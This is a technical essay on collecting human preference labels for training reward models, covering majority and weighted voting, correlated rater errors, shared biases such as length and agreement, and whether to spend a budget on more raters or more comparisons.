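In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) used the majority formula to show that the value of extra labels depends on how accurate the labellers are. Going from one labeller to three raises the majority label's accuracy by about eight percentage points if each labeller is right 70% of the time, while going from three to eleven raises it by less than three points if each is right 90% of the time. They then trained classifiers on 12 datasets and found that repeated labelling was sometimes, but not always, a better use of money than labelling new examples. Their main cost comparison used five labels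 for each repeatedly labelled example.

Sheng and colleagues simulated the raters by taking data with known answers and flipping each answer with a fixed probability, so the errors were independent and every example was equally difficult. They list both assumptions as limitations. They also chose to use five without testing whether it was optimal.

Their more useful finding is that examples shouldn't all get the same number of labels. They gave each example three labels, then added more to the examples whose answers were most in doubt, judging by both the existing labels and a trained model's predictions. When labels were right 60% of the time, the resulting classifiers averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when the labels were divided equally among the examples.

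The obvious method, always choosing the example with the most evenly split vote, worked badly in the long run. If raters are right only 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 is almost certainly correct, but it still looks divided. The procedure kept adding labels to such examples and never returned to those where the first three raters had agreed on the wrong answer.

### Giving better raters more weight

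A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, equal votes are best only if voters are equally competent and neither option is special. Otherwise, when voters make independent errors, the best rule gives more weight to those who are more often right. In the simplest version, a rater's weight is the logarithm of the odds that they are right:

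weight = log(q / (1 − q))

A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the opposite label.

Suppose four people judge a comparison. One is right 90% of the time and the other three 70%. An equal vote, with a coin toss for ties, is right 85% of the time, so the project would do better to ask only the best rater. The formula gives that rater a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.85. The three can therefore overrule the best rater only if they all agree, and the weighted vote is right 91% of the time.

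The difficulty is learning how accurate each rater is without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published a solution in 1979, which Ipeirotis (2011) describes as a loop:

1. Guess the correct labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the raters with fewer errors.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the guesses settle.

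The full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each correct answer, instead of a single accuracy. Ipeirotis's example is a worker who marked pornographic websites as suitable for a general audience. In preference data, the same approach could detect a rater who tends to choose the response shown first.

Snow and colleagues tested a simpler variant, estimating each worker's error rates from a small set of items that experts had labelled. Weighting votes by these error rates raised accuracy over equal votes by 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another, averaged over groups of two to ten workers. If each worker is right 75% of the time, 4 points is a little less than the gain from going from three raters to five, and the only extra labels the project pays for are the experts'.

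These weights can harm preference data as well as improve it, because the loop treats disagreement with the group as error. Like NVIDIA's removal of raters, it can penalise both carelessness and unusual tastes. Careless raters are also harder to find when two responses are close in quality, because in Liu and colleagues' model a careful rater facing two equally good responses is as unpredictable as someone flipping a coin. The method also needs raters whose work overlaps, which PRISM lacks, and a record of who gave each label, which the published HelpSteer2 scores don't include.

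## When more raters do not help, or make the label worse

The formula for majority accuracy assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that each is right more than half the time on every comparison. When raters make the same mistakes, extra raters improve accuracy less than the formula predicts. When most raters are wrong about some comparisons, extra raters can make the whole dataset less accurate.

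### When raters make the same mistakes

Suppose k raters score a response, each rater's error has variance v, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of r. The average of their errors then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent errors has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters, the number of independent raters who would carry as much information as the group:

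n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Error correlation (r) | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

If r is 0.2, even a million raters are worth less than five independent ones.

Nobody knows which row fits preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the formula to hired raters but note that researchers have not directly measured the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured it for AI judges. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

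Raters who work for the same company, with the same training and schedule, may share more errors than strangers do. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors within a group, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. By the same formula, 1,000 raters in groups of 100 would be equivalent to about 92, so recruiting from more places can help more than recruiting more people from one.

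A bias that pushes everyone in the same direction is worse, because adding raters doesn't remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressed raters may favour emotionally comforting responses. If a fifth of the labels came from such raters, and stress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, its share of the votes would rise by three points however many labels the project collected. This is still a hypothesis, and most of the evidence that such work is stressful comes from content moderation rather than preference rating.

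### Why high agreement is not enough

The error correlation r is easy to confuse with ρ, the correlation between two raters' scores in the Spearman–Brown formula. A high ρ is usually a good sign, because raters who detect the same real differences in quality will give similar scores. A high r is always bad, but it also raises ρ, because shared errors make scores similar too. The Spearman–Brown formula then counts those errors as reliability.

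For example, suppose 30% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from real quality, 14% from a bias that all raters share and 56% from individual error. The error correlation is 0.14/0.70, or 0.2, while ρ is 0.44.

| Raters averaged | Reliability by Spearman–Brown | Share of variance from real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.68 |

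With ten raters, the project could report an excellent reliability of 0.89, even though two fifths of the variation in their average scores would be unrelated to quality.

Low agreement limits how much error raters can share. If the shared bias is unrelated to quality, r cannot be higher than ρ. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people scored the output of eight systems with a ρ of only 0.116, which gave their average a reliability of 0.282. Those raters probably did not share a strong bias. A strong shared bias is more possible in datasets with high agreement.

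### Biases that raters may share

Length is the most studied candidate. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other in 58.7% of MultiPref judgments, and that raters preferred the longer one in 73% of those. However, a longer answer may also be more complete, so raters who choose it aren't necessarily making a mistake.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate style from content by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the exaggerated features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12), so exaggerating them did not generally make people prefer an answer. This suggests that much of the 73% in MultiPref reflects the content of the longer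 responses.

Votes on responses with citations provide clearer evidence of a mistake by raters, since a source that doesn't support a claim adds nothing to it. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on AI systems that search the web. Irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) increased a response's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Many voters apparently noticed the citations without checking them.

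Raters may also like responses that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how strongly responses endorsed users' claims. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
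|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The first column alone doesn't show a bias, because a good response should agree with a user who is right. The second column is better evidence, and the datasets differ greatly in it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that people who label responses to their own prompts will reward agreement most, because they share the misconception in the prompt. The figure for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own questions, fits this conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and topics.

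Evidence about confidence is less direct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is about how much people rely on a model's answers, not which of two responses they prefer. People who trust a confident wrong answer would probably also vote for it, but that is an inference.

A shared bias does the most damage when it is larger than the difference in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the better response leads by 0.5, a rater chooses it 62% of the time. *BA-DPO* estimates the advantage of a markedly longer response in MultiPref at 0.99 on the same scale. If that advantage were all bias and the worse response were markedly longer, the better response would trail by 0.49 and a rater would choose it only 38% of the time. A majority vote would then be less accurate than one rater.

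### An inverted U from independent raters

In a hypothetical dataset, raters are right 90% of the time on 60% of the comparisons, and 40% of the time on the rest. Each rater judges alone, without seeing the others' votes.

| Raters per comparison | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy where q = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Majority accuracy where q = 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
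| Whole dataset | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.662 |

Accuracy is highest with three raters. With eleven, it is slightly lower than with one, and it falls towards 0.60 as more are added, because a very large group gets every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. Accuracy therefore follows an inverted U as the number of raters grows, even without any coordination problems.

The curve peaks because extra raters stop helping on the easy comparisons before they stop hurting on the hard ones. Three raters already fix most of the mistakes on the easy comparisons, so a fourth and fifth add little. On the hard ones, q is close to one half, so a majority approaches certain error slowly and keeps getting worse as raters are added. Going from one rater to three, the easy comparisons add 4.3 percentage points and the hard ones take away 1.9. Going from three to five, the easy comparisons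 add 1.2 points and the hard ones take away 1.4.

The raters err independently on each comparison, but across the whole dataset their errors have a correlation of r = 0.29 because errors cluster in the hard comparisons. The effective-number formula would give a ceiling of 3.5 effective raters and no decline in label accuracy as raters are added. A project therefore can't tell from r alone whether more raters would be useless or harmful.

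The example also depends on what counts as correct. If the correct label is whatever most of the rater pool would choose, as Dorner and Hardt define it, q can't be below one half, so the curve can't turn down. It can turn down only under some other standard, such as the facts, an expert's judgment or the preferences of users whose values differ from the raters'.

In this example, adding raters does little harm at the panel sizes projects normally use. Moving from three raters to seven lowers accuracy by one percentage point but more than doubles the cost.

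### When small groups beat large ones

Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, studied this kind of mixture to find out whether committees should be larger; their full study appeared in the journal *Decision* in 2018. A committee decides many questions by majority vote and can't tell beforehand which ones most of its members will get wrong. Galesic and colleagues conclude that a moderate-sized group is best when two conditions hold:

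- Accuracy on easy questions is further above one half than accuracy on difficult questions is below it.
- Easy questions are more common.

A small group chosen at random from a larger one can be more accurate than the larger one. When only a few people in the larger group are right about a difficult question, they sometimes happen to make up most of the small group.

The conditions are a useful guide but not an exact rule. If each person's accuracy is 0.9 on 55% of questions and 0.2 on the rest, both conditions hold, yet one person is right 58.5% of the time and a majority of three only 58.1%. Larger groups do worse still. Three people beat one only if the gain on easy questions is larger than the loss on difficult ones, weighted by how common each kind is.

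*Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017), a set of lecture slides, gives estimates from elections, medicine, economics and general knowledge that all meet the first condition. Accuracy averaged 0.81 to 0.88 on easy questions and 0.34 to 0.43 on difficult ones. Galesic concludes that groups of five to nine can do as well as larger ones or better. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, writes in its account of the study that the result applies to questions with a right answer, not to choices on which "different people simply prefer different things".

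Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, reached a similar conclusion about animals choosing between two options, such as patches of food. In their first model, each animal either observes one cue independently or follows a second cue, which looks the same to all of them. A large group is nearly always right only if more than half of its members observe the first cue and get it right. Otherwise it is only as accurate as the common cue.

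Raters who sometimes judge by length would behave the same way. Say each rater has a 60% chance of comparing the content, which leads to the right choice 80% of the time, and otherwise picks the longer response, which is better in only half of the comparisons. When the longer response is worse, a rater is right only by comparing the content and choosing correctly, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Overall accuracy is 0.680 with one rater and 0.715 with three, and peaks at 0.725 with seven. It then falls slowly towards 0.50 as more raters are added, even though they compare the content more often than not. If they did so 65% of the time, the probability of 0.48 would rise to 0.52, and a large enough group would almost always be right.

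Kao and Couzin's second model has a single cue that sometimes misleads the whole group, such as a smell in turbulent water. The 60–40 dataset above is one case, with accuracy 0.25 above a midpoint of 0.65 in one condition and 0.25 below it in the other. Large groups approach perfect accuracy only if accuracy in the worse condition stays above one half, which is true of a third of the possible combinations of values. In most of the others a single animal does best, and moderate groups do best in only a small region. The second model therefore supports moderate groups less strongly than Galesic's work does. These shares treat all values as equally likely, so they don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

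*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result in people. It compared two kinds of puzzle that were about equally hard to solve, but one kind had solutions that were easier to verify. People were better at recognising right and wrong solutions to the puzzles that were easier to verify. For some of the puzzles that were harder to verify, increasing the size of a nominal group, whose members work separately, could make the group less accurate. The same may be true of preference raters who have to judge a long proof or a medical answer.

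### How to find confidently wrong labels

Raters' votes alone can't reveal these comparisons, because the votes look the same whether the crowd agrees on a right answer or a wrong one. Agreement is normally a good sign, and in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), crowd workers' accuracy usually fell quickly as their agreement fell. To find the exceptions, a project needs experts to check comparisons on which the crowd strongly agrees.

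The check becomes more informative as more raters agree. This table compares the 60–40 dataset with one that has the same average accuracy, but where raters are right 70% of the time on every comparison.

| Raters who all agree | Unanimous labels that are wrong, q = 0.7 throughout | Unanimous labels that are wrong, 60–40 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 8.0% |

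The datasets look fairly similar with two raters, but with five, experts would overturn more than five times as many unanimous labels in the 60–40 dataset.

Jha ran this kind of check on MultiPref. On 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but in 9.2% of these cases the two pairs chose opposite winners. Agreement within a pair therefore doesn't prove that the label is right. The 9.2% rate isn't evidence of a shared bias either, because four independent raters who were each right 82% of the time would produce about the same rate, ignoring ties. Adding more crowdworkers to the disputed comparisons would help show whether their mistakes are random or shared, since extra labels would cancel out most random mistakes but not shared ones.

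The experts may also be wrong. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref comparison gave different labels about half the time, so one expert's opinion is a poor standard for judging other labels. Where possible, checkers should verify facts or agree on a reason for overturning a label.

A random sample may contain few comparisons that would reveal a bias, so a project that suspects a length bias can check cases in which a short response is correct and a long one contains an error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a similar audit for agreement, with separate checks for valid and invalid claims. If raters choose the right response less than half the time in such cases, adding more raters like them will make those labels worse.

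### What to change instead of the number of raters

In the 60–40 dataset, raising each rater's accuracy on the hard comparisons from 0.40 to 0.55 would increase the accuracy of a three-person majority from 0.724 to 0.813. Accuracy would also no longer fall as more raters were added, and would reach 0.842 with seven, because each rater would be slightly more likely to be right than wrong on the hard comparisons.

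Better instructions are the cheapest way to attempt this. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) told annotators to focus on objective errors, to raise agreement. Such an instruction can stop raters from rewarding style, but only if they can find the errors. It also changes what the label means, which is a disadvantage if the goal is to learn what people like.

More detailed instructions don't always help. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to evaluate legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the attorneys compared two documents directly, they favoured the one intended to be better about 67% of the time. Scores from a detailed list of criteria were higher for that document only 54% of the time and took more than twice as long to produce. The intended levels came from different prompts, so they are an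 imperfect standard, but the result suggests that a checklist won't necessarily correct raters' overall impressions.

Skilled raters can be less swayed by superficial features. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, the coefficient for response length was 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. Its voters also preferred responses whose citations supported their claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed SciArena's votes and found no significant length effect. The platforms also have different questions, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

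Expertise did not solve the problem in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the responses for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than those two safety scores did. Clarity and completeness are real merits, so the clinicians didn't necessarily choose badly. But a project that needs safe answers should ask raters about safety directly instead of relying on experts' overall preferences.

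Experts are also less useful together if they make the same mistakes. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites Hogarth (1978), who showed that independent judges can outperform more expert judges who are not independent. For instance, if five experts each have an error variance of 0.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average has an error variance of 0.34. Five amateurs with twice the error variance but a correlation of 0.1 do better, at 0.28.

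Search tools and reference documents can help raters check claims they couldn't otherwise assess. Tools that suggest an answer are riskier, because everyone who accepts a wrong suggestion makes the same mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed an AI system's proposed labels. Those with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors, and paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.

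Giving better raters more weight, as Dawid and Skene's method does, can't replace these remedies. If most of the group prefers the longer wrong answer, the method lowers the weight of the few who chose correctly.

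## Training a reward model: more raters or more comparisons

A project that can afford 10,000 labels could collect one for each of 10,000 comparisons or five for each of 2,000. The majority label from five raters is more accurate than a single rater's label, but a reward model can be accurate even if many of its training labels are wrong. The model is used to predict which response people would prefer in comparisons that nobody has labelled, and its predictions may be better if it is trained on the 10,000 comparisons, even though each label is less reliable.

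### Why single noisy labels can be enough

A dataset might contain 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by one rater, in which one response answers the question in its first sentence and the other buries the answer. If raters choose the direct response 70% of the time, 300 labels favour the buried answer. Training only has to estimate how much directness matters, which it can do without identifying those 300 labels. The 1,000 labels measure the 70% to within about 1.5 percentage points, because errors cancel out across similar comparisons just as several raters' errors cancel out on one comparison.

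Random errors still make preferences harder to measure. If raters press the wrong button on a fifth of comparisons, a response that 90% of them prefer will win only 74% of the labels. It still gets the higher score, but the gap between the scores shrinks. On close comparisons, the project needs about 2.8 times as many labels to measure the gap equally well.

Liu and colleagues write that noise rates above 20% are common in preference datasets. They cite several studies, including a 2024 one by Gao and colleagues, showing that noisy or flipped labels can make the final language model much worse. Labels on new comparisons also dilute random noise, so these findings alone aren't a reason to hire more raters per comparison. Neither more raters nor more comparisons from the same pool would cancel out errors that the raters share.

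### How much each label adds

A simple reward model describes each response by a list of numbers called features, such as its length and its number of citations, and adds them up with a weight on each. Training has to find the weights, w. If z is the difference between the features of responses A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·z))

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine the weights. Let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 otherwise. The slope of the label's log-probability with respect to w is (y − p)z, and the average square of y − p is p(1 − p). The information in one label is therefore the matrix:

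p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) depends on how evenly people split between the two responses, and zzᵀ depends on which features differ between them. A second label on the same comparison adds the same matrix again, while a label on a new comparison can add information about other weights.

Suppose the responses in one comparison differ only by one unit of accuracy, and those in another differ only by one unit of politeness. Raters are split almost evenly on both, so each label contributes 0.25.

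| Where four labels go | Information about the weight on accuracy | Information about the weight on politeness |
|---|---|---|
| All on the accuracy comparison | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two on each comparison | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With all four labels on the accuracy comparison, the project learns nothing about politeness, and a hundred more raters there wouldn't help.

The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for an even split to 0.09 when 90% of people agree, so labels on close comparisons are more informative. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labeling pairs with small predicted differences in reward was better. However, the labels came from a model standing in for people, and the study assumed that every pair cost the same to label, though people may need longer for close calls.

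The choice of responses to compare also matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets that pair the best of N responses with a weaker one. A larger N widens the gap in quality between the two but leaves fewer comparisons among middling responses. The paper recommends a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating responses is the main constraint.

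### When repeated labels are as good as new comparisons

Once a dataset covers all the features many times over, repeating a comparison is almost as useful as adding one. The calculation is simplest if raters score how much better A is than B instead of choosing a winner. Let B be the label budget, m the raters per comparison, d the number of features and v the variance of one rater's error. If the features are independent and bell-shaped with a variance of 1, the expected squared error, added up over all the weights, is:

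v × d / (B − m(d + 1))

This holds as long as there are more than d + 1 comparisons. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the error relative to using one rater per comparison is:

| Raters per comparison | Comparisons | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 1.01 | 4.52 |

Repeating comparisons does almost no harm with ten features but a great deal with a thousand. It's hard to know which column is closer to a real reward model. A language model has billions of adjustable weights, but it has learned much about what makes text good from its earlier training, so it may only need to learn a small number of things from the preference labels.

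*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a similar result for choices between two options, using logistic regression, which has the same form as Bradley–Terry. If a project collects m labels on each of n comparisons and keeps every label, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm) when n is very large. Only the total number of labels matters, so labeling a comparison again helps as much as labeling a new one.

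That changes if the model can't reproduce how often raters really choose each response, for example because some raters are more consistent than others. The squared error is then proportional to:

(E + N/m) / n

Here E comes from the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real ones, and N comes from the randomness of individual labels. Extra raters reduce only the error from randomness. Cheng and colleagues don't fix the label budget, but if it is fixed at B labels, then n = B/m and the expression becomes (mE + N)/B, which is lowest with one rater per comparison. If E is a quarter of N, five raters per comparison give 1.8 times the squared error of one.

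### What a majority vote throws away

These results assume that training uses every label. Many projects keep only the majority winner from three or five labels, which discards information about the size of the score gap. If M is the probability that A wins the vote, the remaining information is the squared slope of M with respect to the score gap, divided by M(1 − M). The table converts this information into the equivalent number of single labels.

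| Share of people who prefer A | Majority of 3 is worth | Majority of 5 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 labels | 3.5 labels |
| 75% | 1.8 labels | 2.2 labels |
| 90% | 0.96 labels | 0.63 labels |

When 90% of people prefer A, the majority label of five raters is less informative about A's true share than one rater's label. A will almost certainly win the vote whether that share is 90% or 97%, so the result barely distinguishes them.

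Cheng and colleagues found the same effect for large groups. Majority labels are informative only where the vote could go either way, and with m raters per comparison, the share of such comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. In their standard case, the squared error therefore falls in proportion to 1/√m instead of 1/m as raters are added to a fixed set of comparisons. With a fixed budget, quadrupling the raters per comparison would roughly double the squared error.

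Majority labels also exaggerate the difference in scores. If 75% of people prefer A, the correct difference is 1.10. The majority of three raters chooses A 84% of the time, so a model trained on those labels as if they were individual choices will learn a difference of 1.69.

Majority labels are more robust when the model doesn't match how raters choose. In that case, the error from using every label stops falling as the number of labels per comparison, m, grows, while the error from majority labels continues to fall slowly. A team that doubts its model and already has many labels per comparison may therefore do better by merging them into majority labels, but this isn't a reason to buy more of them.

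### Earlier experiments with classifiers

In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) compared labeling the same examples repeatedly with labeling new ones at a fixed budget. They trained programs to sort examples into two classes and simulated raters by flipping correct answers at random. When the raters were right 55% of the time, repeated labels gave better results on only five of 12 real datasets. Those five had at least 100 features each.

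Their explanation is that flexible models memorise wrong labels. Suppose a program has to learn that people over 65 are senior citizens. A few wrong labels barely matter if it can only set one cut-off age, but if it can treat every age separately, one wrong label may lead it to classify 72-year-olds as not senior citizens. In simulations with 500 labels and raters who were right 75% of the time, logistic regression did best with one label per example, while decision trees, which are more flexible, did better with several labels per example.

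The advantage of repeated labels disappeared as the number of labels grew. With decision trees and raters who were 75% accurate, single labels overtook repeated ones at about 60,000 labels. With raters who were 55% accurate, this happened at about 4,000.

Lin and colleagues found that repeated labels helped most when raters were right about 65% to 75% of the time. They had expected the greatest benefit when raters were barely better than chance. But at 55% accuracy, a majority of three is only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than one rater, about a quarter of the gain at 75%. The gain at 55% is too small to make up for having fewer examples.

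Reward models can memorise labels. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained a standard reward model on MultiPref, a third pass through the data made it worse at predicting unseen MultiPref labels. This is a reason to use cleaner labels or stop training earlier. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team used a single pass in its early experiments, which leaves less opportunity for memorising.

*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) examines whether to merge labels that a project already has. It recommends keeping labels separate when raters are few or make many mistakes, and merging them otherwise. The paper's evidence for merging is better than its evidence for keeping labels separate. On photographs with few labelling errors and 49 labels each, standard training reached 81.66% accuracy with majority labels and 80.81% with separate ones, and the overall advantage of merging on this dataset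 was statistically significant.

Wei and colleagues' evidence for keeping labels separate on real data is weak. With three labels per photograph, about 18% of them wrong, separate labels scored 89.77% and majority labels 89.52%. The test comparing the two methods gave p = 0.71, so the difference could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues treated p-values above 0.05 as proof of a difference, the reverse of the usual rule.

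Wei and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that merging loses most when the task is easy. But a split vote means different things in their models. Wei and colleagues' theory assumes that each item has a right answer, as a photograph of a cat does, and that wrong labels are errors unrelated to how close the decision was. In Cheng and colleagues' model, as in Bradley–Terry, a 60–40 vote indicates a smaller gap than a 90–10 vote. That makes their analysis the better guide to preference data, at least where raters' disagreements reflect how close the responses are.

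### What experiments with reward models show

The Skywork team tested quantity against quality on an early version of its dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial model. But training on only about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, gave a reward model with 8 billion parameters a higher average score on six benchmarks than the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

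Errors average out when they are random. Language models produced many of the labels in public preference data, and their mistakes may be shared, so adding millions more labels with the same biases wouldn't cancel them.

The team also tested how human annotators should work, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
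| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of comparisons, and the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check. That variation could explain the 0.4-point gain but not the 3.2-point gain. A project might gain more by giving one rater better tools than by hiring a second, although the Skywork team didn't vary the number of raters.

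Kaufmann and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that repeated preference labels contain useful information. Their method, ResponseRank, trains a reward model to give larger score differences to comparisons on which MultiPref's four raters agreed more. This added 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and matched the standard method with about 30% fewer comparisons. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear would be cheaper than hiring three more people, but using those answers added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

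The 30% reduction is in the number of comparisons, not labels. Seven thousand comparisons with four raters each require 28,000 labels, which would be enough for 28,000 comparisons with one rater each. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test that alternative.

A decisive experiment would fix the total number of labels, vary the number of raters per comparison and measure the accuracy of the resulting reward models. A brief literature search found no such experiment. MultiPref has enough labels for a small version. Researchers could train one reward model on one label from each of 8,000 comparisons and another on all four labels from each of 2,000, then test both on the remaining comparisons.

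Wen, Zhang and Tan ran the closest recent test in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), using three collections of conversations in which three annotators had labelled the emotion in each turn. They compared spreading labels evenly over the turns with giving some turns all three labels and others none, at five budgets averaging between 0.5 and 2.5 labels per turn. They then measured how well the available labels predicted the annotators' votes on the next turn.

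Spreading the budget across more items did better in all 15 combinations of collection and budget, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. This supports covering more items, but the alternative tested was extreme, and neighbouring turns in a conversation are more closely related than most preference comparisons. In a separate test, the first annotator's vote on a turn improved predictions of another annotator's vote on that turn 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second vote did.

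### When repeated labels pay

The argument for single labels assumes that new comparisons are free. They nearly are for an ordinary chatbot, because a language model can generate two responses for a fraction of a cent. They cost much more if a physician has to write each prompt or an AI agent has to work for hours to produce each response.

Let C be the cost of preparing a comparison and L the cost of a label. A dataset then costs n(C + mL), and its squared error, if training uses every label, is proportional to (E + N/m)/n. The product of the two is smallest when:

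m = √((C/L) × (N/E))

Suppose the label noise N is four times the model mismatch E. If preparing a comparison costs a tenth as much as labelling it, the formula gives 0.6, so one rater is best. If preparing it costs ten times as much, the formula gives about six raters. A project with a fixed set of prompts and money left over should also buy repeated labels, since it has no new comparisons to spend it on.

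Low label accuracy is a weaker reason to repeat labels. Lin and colleagues' results favour repeated labels when raters are moderately accurate and the budget is small, but not when raters are close to guessing, in which case the project should first find out why.

A dataset can also combine cheap labels with more accurate ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* studied classification tasks at different labelling costs. In some cases it was best to buy many cheap labels, in others a few accurate ones, and in others a mixture, which gave higher accuracy for less money than either kind alone.

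Measuring how opinion divides on a particular comparison requires labels from several people. With one label per comparison, a dataset can show that people usually split 70–30 on a certain kind of question, but not that they split 50–50 on one unusual example. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on soft labels from between 3 and 100 annotators per item. According to Wen and colleagues, it found that different measures of success stop improving at different numbers of annotators. A project should therefore decide how it will measure success before choosing the number of raters.

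### Relabelling only disputed comparisons

A project can also begin with one label per comparison and buy more only where a label looks wrong. To find those labels, the project trains a reward model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels on the rest. It then sends any comparison where the prediction differs from the label to more raters. The predictions have to be for held-out comparisons because the model may have memorised the labels it trained on.

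A hypothetical project has 10,000 comparisons with one label each. Its raters are right 80% of the time, its reward model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model and the label then disagree on 2,900 comparisons, and the label is wrong in 1,700 of them. The project asks two more raters about each of the 2,900 and takes the majority of the three labels.

| Where the 5,800 extra labels go | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Wrong labels left |
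|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,900 disputed comparisons | 1,088 | 48 | 960 |
| 2,900 comparisons chosen at random | 371 | 93 | 1,722 |

Relabelling disputed comparisons removes almost four times as many errors, but spending the money on 5,800 new comparisons might improve the reward model more.

The calculation is too optimistic if the model and the raters make the same mistakes. A reward model that has learned its raters' preference for length will predict the same wrong labels on long answers, so the project won't check those labels. Like weighted voting, the method can also treat unusual tastes as errors, but keeping the original labels with the new ones records the disagreement.

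The Skywork team used a version of this method in which language models did most of the relabelling. For each comparison that the reward model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar ones for relabelling. It retrieved fewer when the model was right, for example three if the model gave the correct response a probability of 0.7. At the later, fully automatic stage, language models rechecked only the pairs where the reward model's preference differed from the existing label. The reward model improved further when the team added discarded pairs back with the winner and loser swapped, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

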